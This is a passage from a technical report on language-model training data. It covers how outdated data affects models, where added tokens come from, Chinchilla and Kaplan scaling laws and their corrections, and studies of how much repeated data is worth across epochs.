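That comparison probably overstates the change for developers. The study counts pages that a person wrote and a model only polished. Almost four-fifths of the increase came from poorly connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and quality filters would discard some of them anyway. The share on the best-connected sites was 11.6%. Older snapshots, with their human text, also remain in the archive.

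### What it costs to train on old text

If older text could have replaced newer text in quantity, the only remaining harm from a halt in writing would be that training data goes out of date. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of outdated data directly in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They built four versions of the same web corpus, ending in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each. They then fine-tuned every model on dated examples from five tasks involving news, Twitter posts and scientific papers, and tested it on examples from different years.

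Each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, while each year between the fine-tuning examples and the test lowered them by 2.8 points. With older pretraining text, scores fell most on news tasks, by 0.6 to 0.7 points a year, and fell by 0.2 points a year on the scientific task. Fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test did not make up for old pretraining text.

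If the loss is linear, five years without new text would lower scores by about two points on tasks like these, which the researchers chose because their content changes over time. Scores on arithmetic or grammar tests should fall less. The loss may be greater for models far larger than 1.5 billion parameters, since a model with only 20 million showed almost no effect. Models trained on 2022 text also did worse than older models on questions from the Obama years, but the loss was steeper when the test was newer than the training text.

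Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) later found the same pattern in loss. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, they trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three public web corpora, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. They tested every model on every year and compared its loss with that of the model trained on text from the test year, which removes differences in how hard each year's text is to predict. The extra loss grew smoothly with the gap in years, and again grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text.

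In one comparison, models trained on only the last five years of web text usually had lower loss on the following year's web pages and biomedical papers than models trained on all web text up to that point. On papers from the preprint server arXiv, neither choice was clearly better. Older text is therefore less useful for predicting the next year's web text, though how much less depends on the subject.

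Some of this drift has causes other than changes in what people write. The composition of the corpora shifted most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage, and the amount of machine-written text rose quickly after 2022. Part of the measured disadvantage of old data therefore comes from differences in the crawl. Both experiments used small models by current standards, and neither measured reasoning or programming ability. They suggest that older data makes models modestly worse, but they don't establish how a halt would affect skills that depend on recent text, such as using new software libraries.

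### Where the added tokens came from

The amount of text in Common Crawl grew in 2017 because the organisation changed which pages it collected, rather than because people wrote more. It began adding pages within two links of the million most popular sites. The number of distinct sites doubled or tripled that year in the corpora that Thomas and colleagues examined.

Developers also drew on more kinds of sources. Longpre and colleagues compiled the make-up of well-known training sets. GPT-2's text came entirely from web pages, while GPT-3's was 82% web pages, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. Languages other than English made up 7% of GPT-3's text. By 2022, they made up 22% of the text for Google's PaLM, and code made up 5%. For BLOOM, a multilingual model from an international research project, 71% of the text was in languages other than English and 10% was code.

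The South Korean company SK Telecom assembled about 16.2 trillion candidate tokens for the 688-billion-parameter model described in the *A.X K2 Technical Report*. English web pages made up 9.1 trillion of these, mostly from a ready-made public corpus, and the company's own crawl of Korean pages added 1.4 trillion. The rest of the training mix came from code, scientific and mathematical text, books, web pages in other languages, and synthetic text. To recover text from PDF files, the company used one model to transcribe page images and another to identify the layout.

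SK Telecom used 8.2 trillion tokens in pretraining, of which at most 5.1 trillion (62%) were unique tokens from the English and Korean web collections. The first and longest stage used 40% of the available English text and 82% of the Korean, because the English text was filtered much more heavily. Developers keep most of the text in smaller languages because it is scarce.

Synthetic text has become the largest new source in some recent models. For Trinity Large, Sirovatka and colleagues describe a mix of 20 trillion tokens, of which the run processed 17 trillion. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for it:

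- about 6.5 trillion from rewriting English web pages, for instance as questions and answers or in the style of a textbook
- about 1 trillion in other languages, made in a similar way
- about 0.8 trillion of code

About 40% of Trinity Large's training text was synthetic, if all the synthetic text generated for it went into the mix. The share would be about 45% for the K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion tokens, if the run used each of the roughly 10 trillion generated tokens once. *Motif 3* also lists synthetic question-and-answer pairs among its sources.

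By the same calculation, Trinity Large was trained on about 10 trillion tokens of human-written text and K2-Horizon on about 12 trillion. Both figures are below the 15.6 trillion tokens of all kinds that Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B in 2024. The recent growth in token counts may therefore have involved no growth in human text for these models.

Models can produce almost unlimited synthetic text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's systems generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But most of the synthetic text in Trinity Large is a rewording of pages that people wrote, so it extends the supply of human text more than it replaces it. Later sections cover experiments on how much a reworded page adds to training.

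### Whether developers have run short

In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall AI scaling. Some developers later sounded more certain. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said at a research conference in December 2024 that data was no longer keeping up with compute, and in April 2025 OpenAI staff described data as a limit when discussing their work on GPT-4.5. They were well placed to know, but OpenAI has published no token count for GPT-4.5, so outsiders cannot tell how much text the company had, or whether it was short of text in general or only of the best text.

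SK Telecom, by contrast, reported in 2026 that it had 16.2 trillion candidate tokens, far more than it could process in about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, so it picked the half it expected to be most useful. It expects more data would improve the model. Sirovatka and colleagues likewise trained on 17 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens they had prepared.

These cases are weak evidence about companies with far more compute. By the 6ND formula, A.X K2 took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, less than a twentieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. With Meta's compute and a model with the same number of active parameters, SK Telecom could have processed about 190 trillion tokens, almost twelve times its whole candidate pool. It would more likely have trained a larger model, but would also have had to find more text or repeat what it had.

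Academic researchers still mostly describe the shortage as a future problem. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write that pretraining will likely reach a stage where models train many times on a limited dataset, and Kim and colleagues designed their experiments expecting the same. A developer with a modest budget still runs out of compute before it runs out of text. A developer with a hundred times as much compute could already run short of public text, especially if it relied on Common Crawl alone.

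## What scaling laws say a larger dataset is worth

Researchers use scaling laws to estimate how much more training text would improve a model, and so how much a developer loses by running short of it. They fit these laws to hundreds of small training runs and use them to plan much larger ones.

### The loss formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula that most later work uses:

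L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to measured losses.

The constant E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since text is never fully predictable. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) describe A/N^α as the loss added when a model is too small to represent all the patterns in language, and B/D^β as the loss added by training on too little text. This second term, the data term, determines how much a larger dataset lowers the loss.

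With β at 0.35, doubling the tokens removes about a fifth of the data term. The next doubling removes a fifth of what is left but takes twice as many new tokens, so the return per token falls quickly. The data and model-size terms are added together, so increasing only tokens or only parameters can't reduce the loss below the other term.

The formula also gives the compute-optimal split. Since training compute C is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget who chooses N has also chosen D = C/(6N). Substituting this leaves a formula in N alone:

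L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N lowers the middle term but raises the last one, because less compute remains for processing tokens. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

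The exponents a and b add to 1. If α and β are equal, both a and b are one half, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go into ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens. The number of tokens per parameter then stays fixed, at a level that depends on A and B. If α is larger than β, the model term shrinks faster than the data term, so more of the added compute should go into tokens.

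### From larger models to longer training

The first influential estimate of how to split compute between parameters and tokens favoured larger models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, reported results from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. It found that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. The paper recommended training very large models on a relatively modest amount of text and stopping well before the loss levelled off.

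This advice helped determine the size of GPT-3 and several later models, most of which processed about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models of their own, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave a = 0.50.
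- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each budget, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. This gave a = 0.49.
- They fitted the loss formula to all the runs. This gave a = 0.46.

All three results meant that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The first method put the best ratio at 20 to 22 tokens per parameter, so a model the size of GPT-3 needed 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as OpenAI had used.

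DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with the same compute it had used for Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens), about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
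| Natural Questions (facts, with five examples) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did much better than Gopher on reading and factual knowledge, but hardly better on some common-sense tests. It scored higher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lower in four.

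The comparison is good but imperfect. DeepMind also switched to a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), which lowers the loss by itself, and slightly changed the tokenizer. Chinchilla's larger dataset was more likely to contain some of the test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench than to tests of text prediction. There were only two runs, with no comparable runs at intermediate sizes.

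### Why Kaplan's estimate was different

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the gap to the fact that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI left embeddings out of their parameter counts. The embeddings are a table that stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. They make up half of a model with about 20 million parameters but very little of a large one. Leaving them out makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

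Pearce and Song used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to simulate models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had used at OpenAI, and like them left embeddings out of the parameter count. The exponent a came out at 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the OpenAI result and then made corrections one at a time. The table gives their results on a large web corpus.

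| Setup | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Match the learning rate schedule to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and it rises gradually during an opening period called warmup. OpenAI's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, more than some small models should have trained on in total. Those models needed extra tokens to get past it, so small models seemed to need a lot of text and large ones relatively little.

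Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the learning rate schedule caused the gap, but both later papers found that it had only a small effect. The two papers differ on how much of the gap comes from counting. Correcting the counting closed 0.13 of the 0.34 gap in the experiments by Porian and colleagues. Both papers arrive at an exponent near 0.50 once they remove the errors. Kaplan's low estimate of the need for text therefore came from how the team ran and measured small experiments, and is not evidence that large models need little text.

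### Correcting the constants

The third method of Hoffmann and colleagues, fitting the loss formula, had given a somewhat different answer from the other two. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated by recovering 240 data points from the colours and positions in a published chart and fitting the formula again. The original and corrected versions are:

Original: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

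Corrected: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes in the original paper. It rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped before reaching the best values because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. A lead author of the original paper confirmed this. The early stop explains why the paper gave a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for a, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs.

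The original constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the other two methods and DeepMind's choice for Chinchilla. The corrected constants imply about 20. They also change the estimated benefit of training on more text, as the predicted losses for Gopher and Chinchilla show.

| Model | Constants | Model term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
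| Gopher | Original | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla | Original | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Gopher | Corrected | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | Corrected | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The two versions predict losses that differ by only 2% or 3%, but for Chinchilla, the original attributes almost twice as much loss to limited text. Estimates of the value of data that use the original constants are therefore probably too high.

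Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher is small with either set, at 0.046 or 0.026 nats. If the formula is roughly right, a drop in loss of only 1% or 2% came with a gain of almost eight points on MMLU, though the new optimizer may have contributed to the gain.

Two later checks support the ratio of 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts differ by up to 15% from those implied by the published model designs. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts, and the ratio stayed near 20 each time. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovers the chart data more precisely and confirms an exponent of about 0.50, with an uncertainty range more than forty times as wide as the one first published.

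### Newer estimates of the best ratio

These checks all reuse DeepMind's training runs, and experiments on other corpora give different ratios of tokens to parameters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two newer web corpora, with no clear trend as compute grows. Meta's extrapolation for Llama 3 gave about 41.

Other work suggests that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls with compute. The constants in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted to models of up to 600 million parameters, are α = 0.283 and β = 0.435. Under the formula for the compute-optimal split, these imply that the best model size grows as C^0.61 and the number of tokens as C^0.39. *Skaling* (2026) also reports a falling ratio, but shows that the estimate depends heavily on the loss formula. Extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,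 ten times beyond the data, the standard formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while a modified formula and a method that needs no formula give 20 to 40.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues instead that α and β are both about one third. The best ratio would then be the same at every scale and depend only on A and B, which a developer can change by improving the model design or the data.

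Some of the disagreement comes from the unit of measurement. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best amount of text per parameter is stable when measured in bytes, not tokens. If that amount were 80 bytes, it would equal 20 tokens with a tokenizer averaging 4 bytes per token, and 16 tokens with one averaging 5.

The exact ratio matters less than the amount of research on it suggests. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, rewrote the loss formula in terms of compute and the token-to-parameter ratio, assuming that α and β are equal. Their version makes it easy to work out how much compute a developer wastes by missing the best ratio by a factor of x:

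wasted compute factor = [(x^η + x^(−η))/2]^(1/η)

Here η is the exponent with which the reducible loss (the part above E) falls as compute grows. The corrected constants give an η of about 0.178 and the following compute requirements.

| Distance from the best ratio, in either direction | 2x | 4x | 10x | 32x | 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach the same loss | 1.04x | 1.18x | 1.6x | 2.7x | 5.5x |

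A developer who trains on 20 tokens per parameter when the best ratio is 10 or 40 wastes only about 4% of the compute. Training wastes much more when the ratio is off by a factor of ten or more, as it was for the largest models of 2020 to 2022.

### How much developers gained by shifting compute to data

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the compute-equivalent gain from this shift by assuming that developers first followed Kaplan's rule exactly and then switched to the compute-optimal split. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, the gain is 3.7x. They account for a total efficiency improvement of 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, and the shift towards data contributed about 16% of that on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 352 came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

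Their formula gives a gain that grows with compute, from none at 10¹⁹ FLOP to 1.8x at 10²¹, 7x at 10²³ and 18x at 10²⁴. The gain is below 10x over much of the range developers have used. Kaplan's rule was close to correct for models of the size his team had trained, but its exponent was wrong, so its recommendations got worse as compute budgets grew.

Even these figures are probably too high. They rely on the original, rounded constants, and the same calculation with the corrected constants gives about 2.4x instead of 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Developers also didn't follow Kaplan's rule exactly, and Gundlach and colleagues note that for many models, nobody outside the company knows what rule the developer used. For Gopher's budget, for example, Kaplan's rule gives roughly 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, a split far more heavily weighted toward parameters than the one DeepMind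 chose.

Applying the loss formula to real models avoids that assumption. The next table gives the factor by which each developer could have cut its training compute and still reached the same predicted loss by splitting the compute optimally.

| Model | Compute (6ND) | Tokens per parameter | Gain, corrected constants | Gain, original constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 | 1.6x | 2.4x |
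| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.1 | 2.0x | 3.1x |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10²³ | 0.5 | 2.9x | 4.9x |

So a better split was worth roughly a two- to fivefold increase in training compute for the leading models of the time. Training compute for frontier models has grown about 5x a year, so the gain was equivalent to a few months to a year of compute growth.

Developers could gain only once by moving compute from parameters to tokens. After they reach the best ratio of tokens to parameters, moving more compute to tokens raises the loss. From then on, tokens should grow with the square root of compute.

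Both effects appear between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1-405B, as training tokens rose 52-fold and compute rose about 120-fold. At GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters, that much compute would have raised the token count 11-fold. The remaining factor of 4.7 came from raising the ratio from 1.7 to 39. Most of the growth in tokens therefore kept the data in proportion to larger training runs. A later section estimates what developers would have lost without it.

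Developers also needed unused text to make the switch. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on the same corpus as Gopher, with a slightly different mix of sources, so DeepMind already had text that the Gopher run had not used. If it had had only 300 billion tokens, it would have had to repeat them almost five times to train Chinchilla for as long.

### Why developers went past 20 tokens per parameter

The compute-optimal split ignores the cost of running a model, which is about 2N FLOP for each token it reads or writes. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore looked for the model that reaches a given loss at the lowest total cost:

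total compute = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens processed in use

Heavier use favours a smaller model trained for longer. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects the model to process 10 trillion tokens in use. Total compute is lowest with a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion tokens of use, switching to 7 billion parameters saves 17%. Sardana and colleagues used the original constants, so the exact sizes would change with the corrected ones.

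Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, is a more extreme case. The corrected formula gives rough figures for it, although Meta used different text and a different tokenizer.

| Option | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 20 tokens per parameter | 8 billion | 0.16 trillion | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 2.16 |
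| Small model, overtrained | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.02 |
| Larger model, same loss | 34 billion | 0.65 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 2.02 |
| Larger model, same compute | 81 billion | 1.5 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.97 |

Overtraining lowers the small model's loss by 0.13 nats, enough to match a model four times its size. This takes 5.5 times as much compute as training the larger model, but the small model needs less than a quarter as much compute to run. The savings offset the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens of use. At the output rate reported for OpenAI's systems in 2024, generating that many tokens would take about three months.

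Experiments confirm that small models keep learning at such high ratios of tokens to parameters, though more slowly than the formula predicts. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, without repeating any text. Their smallest model was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and larger ones at up to 1,000. But when they fitted the formula only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much further tokens would help. The overtrained model in the table therefore probably has a somewhat higher loss than predicted.

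The predictions are very accurate within a narrower range. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models on three corpora, at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. Overtrained models had a higher loss for their compute, but as compute grew, their reducible loss fell at the same rate as that of other models. The team could predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens from small experiments that together used 1/300 of the compute.

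Much of the growth in tokens for small models therefore reduced the compute needed to run a model at a given level of capability, but did not raise the highest level available. This does not apply to Llama 3.1-405B, which was close to compute-optimal.

### Fresh text, constant quality and extrapolation

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs of less than one epoch, so every token was new to the model. Lovelace and colleagues point out that the formula treats a repeated token as if it were new. Several groups have since extended it to cover repetition, which the next section discusses. In its basic form, the formula describes what a developer gains by finding new text or loses by leaving text out.

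The formula also assumes that the new text is as good as the old. D counts tokens regardless of their content, and the constants are fitted to one corpus at a time. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger datasets to help only if the data were high quality. If a developer has to loosen its filters to reach 30 trillion tokens, the added text is worth less than the formula predicts. If it improves the filters while collecting more text, as Meta did between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the model improves by more than the formula predicts from the token count.

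The constants vary widely between corpora. B is 2,085 in the corrected DeepMind fit and 16,597 in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, with a 95% interval from about 7,700 to 34,500 for the latter. Part of that gap has little effect within the range researchers have measured, because a higher B can go with a higher β and give a similar data term, but the fits diverge outside that range.

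Developers have trained models far outside the range of compute used to fit these scaling laws. The largest of DeepMind's nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Chinchilla used almost 200 times as much compute, and Llama 3.1-405B more than 12,000 times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute. If so, following their rule would still produce models that are too large. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in the parabola method that cause larger errors at larger scales. All of these fits are for dense models, but most of the largest recent models with disclosed token counts are mixtures of experts.

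Extrapolations for Llama 3.1-405B differ widely. For its compute budget, the original constants give 270 billion parameters and 23 trillion tokens, and the corrected ones give 620 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Meta's own experiments gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. If Meta was right, either of the other splits would have wasted less than a tenth of the compute, even though the original constants require more than twice as many tokens as the corrected ones.

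## Experiments that repeat the same text

Developers who run out of new text can train on the old text again, but the basic loss formula can't be used to predict how much this helps. Researchers who have tested it agree that a second pass helps almost as much as the same amount of new text, and that too many passes make a model worse. They disagree about how quickly the benefit of each extra pass falls between those two points.

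### Early results

The first large study of repeated text, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022), suggested that repetition could seriously harm a model. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of those tokens were new to the model and 10% came from a small subset repeated many times. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was about 100 passes over 0.1% of the data. That model predicted new text only about as well as a model half its size trained without repeats.

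Repeating a larger subset fewer times, or a smaller subset far more often, did less harm. The damage peaked at about the point where the model could predict the repeated text almost perfectly. The researchers suspect that a model in this middle range can memorise the subset, but that doing so uses up a large part of its capacity. The loss also understated some of the damage. When 3% of the tokens were repeats, the worst-affected model performed as if its size had been cut by a factor of 1.15 on ordinary text, but by a factor of 3 on a test of copying a paragraph it had just read.

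In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) repeated the whole dataset when training T5, an older type of model that learns to fill in missing words. They trained one version on a single pass over about 34 billion tokens of web text and another on 256 passes over 134 million tokens. The loss from using 256 times less unique text was fairly small. The version trained on repeated text filled in 61.7% of the missing tokens correctly, compared with 64.6% for the other, and scored 88.1 instead of 90.0 on a reading test after fine-tuning.

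Repetition hurt larger models more. The biggest T5 model did worse with 134 million unique tokens than the next size down did with 537 million, despite using more compute. Repetition also did less harm when the dataset was larger. Training for 256 passes caused a visible decline with 134 million tokens but not with 537 million. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches the same conclusion mathematically for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model.

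### The effective-data formula

The common advice that training for four epochs on the same text is nearly as good as training on fresh text comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. Its largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, had 0.5% higher loss after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. Across the study, loss differences this small did not lead to differences in downstream task performance.

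To predict other cases, the paper replaces the number of training tokens in the loss formula with a smaller number, the effective data:

D_eff = U × [1 + k × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/k))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and k is a constant that sets how slowly repeated text loses its value, which the paper estimates at about 15. As R grows, the expression in square brackets approaches 1 + k, so under this estimate, repeating a dataset can help at most as much as having about 16 times as many unique tokens.

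Suppose a developer makes five passes over 100 billion tokens. Then (R − 1)/k is 4/15, or 0.267, and e^(−0.267) is 0.766. The four repeats are equivalent to 15 × (1 − 0.766) = 3.51 fresh datasets, so the effective data comes to 451 billion tokens. The 400 billion repeated tokens help as much as 351 billion fresh ones, an average of 0.88 fresh tokens for each repeated token.

| Epochs over 100 billion tokens | Tokens processed | Effective data | Average value of a repeated token | Value of a token in the last pass |
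|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 billion | 197 billion | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 500 billion | 451 billion | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion | 0.36 | 0.08 |

After four epochs, the effective data is 7% below the number of tokens processed. This raises the data term of the loss by less than 3%, because the exponent β is 0.37.

The formula's two weaknesses are that it uses the same k for every model and dataset and that it assumes extra passes never do harm. Some of the paper's own runs contradicted the second assumption. In runs of 44 epochs, for example, the loss began to rise partway through training and ended much higher than the formula predicted.

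### Adding a penalty for overfitting

A model overfits when it keeps getting better at predicting its training text but gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace and colleagues found that the older effective-data formula misses much of this overfitting. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. The formula explained only 58% of the variation in loss among their runs that repeated text, and it was least accurate for large models trained on little text.

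Their own formula counts every token at full value and then adds a penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

The penalty is a constant, P, multiplied by the number of extra passes and by the number of parameters per unique token. In the main experiments, P was about 0.023. A model with 1 billion parameters that makes five passes over 20 billion unique tokens therefore has a penalty of 0.023 × 4 × 1/20, or about 0.005 nats. With only 2 billion unique tokens, the penalty would be ten times as large. This formula explains 95% of the variation among repeated runs. A version with four constants, in which each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before, explains 99%.

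The team then tested the formulas as guides for allocating compute. For a given dataset and compute budget, they used each formula to predict the best model size and number of epochs, then trained a model with those settings. The table shows the resulting losses, converted to nats per token.

| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Standard scaling law | Effective-data formula | Overfitting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
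| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.23 (280 million parameters, 12 epochs) | 3.17 (500 million, 7 epochs) | 3.13 (700 million, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.94 (390 million, 8 epochs) | 2.93 (550 million, 6 epochs) | 2.92 (700 million, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.02 (700 million, 10 epochs) | 2.96 (950 million, 7 epochs) | 2.88 (2.2 billion, 3 epochs) |

The larger model trained for fewer epochs performed better every time. With 500 million unique tokens, doubling the compute raised the loss when developers followed either of the older formulas.

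This contradicts *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which recommended spending extra compute mostly on more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the conflict to the 2023 paper's constants for model size and data, which were fitted to DeepMind's runs instead of its own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the paper's single-pass runs, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99%. With the refitted constants, the effective-data formula also implies using larger models and fewer epochs.

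However, in a direct test from 2023 with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a model 27% smaller than the standard scaling law recommends, trained for more epochs, had a lower loss than a model of the recommended size. Both results could be right, because the models in that test had roughly one parameter for every three or four unique tokens, while the best models in the table had 1.4 to 4.4 parameters for every unique token. The advice to choose a larger model may apply only when compute is very large relative to the amount of unique text. Developers with a fixed dataset would eventually reach that point, but Llama 3.1-405B, with 39 tokens per parameter, was far from it.

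P also depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. A fit to the 2023 runs gives a P of only 0.0029, an eighth of the value above. Strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero, cuts P by about 70%. The best number of epochs also depends on the training recipe. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 1 billion unique tokens did best after 8 epochs with an ordinary recipe and after 32 with one tuned for repetition.

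### How quickly a repeat loses its value

Chai and Xiong measured the value of a repeated token without first fitting a formula. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, for up to 16 epochs and on 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter. For each size, they measured how the loss falls over a single pass through fresh text and used that curve to measure the value of repeated tokens.

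A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one at every ratio of tokens to parameters. (Values above 1 are within the measurement error.) Over eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 at 300 tokens per parameter, and nothing or less at 5. The average fell to one half at a number of epochs that follows a simple rule:

R_half ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

At 20 training tokens per parameter, this gives five to six epochs, slightly above the measured four to five. At 300 tokens per parameter, it gives ten to eleven. Model size hardly mattered at a given ratio of tokens to parameters.

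*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Its authors trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, repeating some datasets more than 60 times. They kept the effective-data formula but let k depend on the model and the dataset:

k = e^10.93 × (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

Both exponents are negative, so repeated text loses its value sooner for larger models and for models with more unique text per parameter. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, k is about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters and about 4 for one with 600 million. The paper calculates that the usual advice to train for four epochs suits models of around 3 billion parameters at that ratio, and that larger models should make fewer passes.

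One way to compare the studies is by the number of epochs at which the average repeated token is worth half as much as a fresh one. In the effective-data formula, this number is about 1 + 1.6k.

| Estimate | Epochs to half value |
|---|---|
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, published k of 15 | 25 |
| The same runs refitted by Lovelace and colleagues, k of 24 | 39 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, their own runs, k of 7.8 | 13 |
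| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, 30 million parameters, 20 unique tokens per parameter | 23 |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, 600 million parameters, 20 unique tokens per parameter | 7 |
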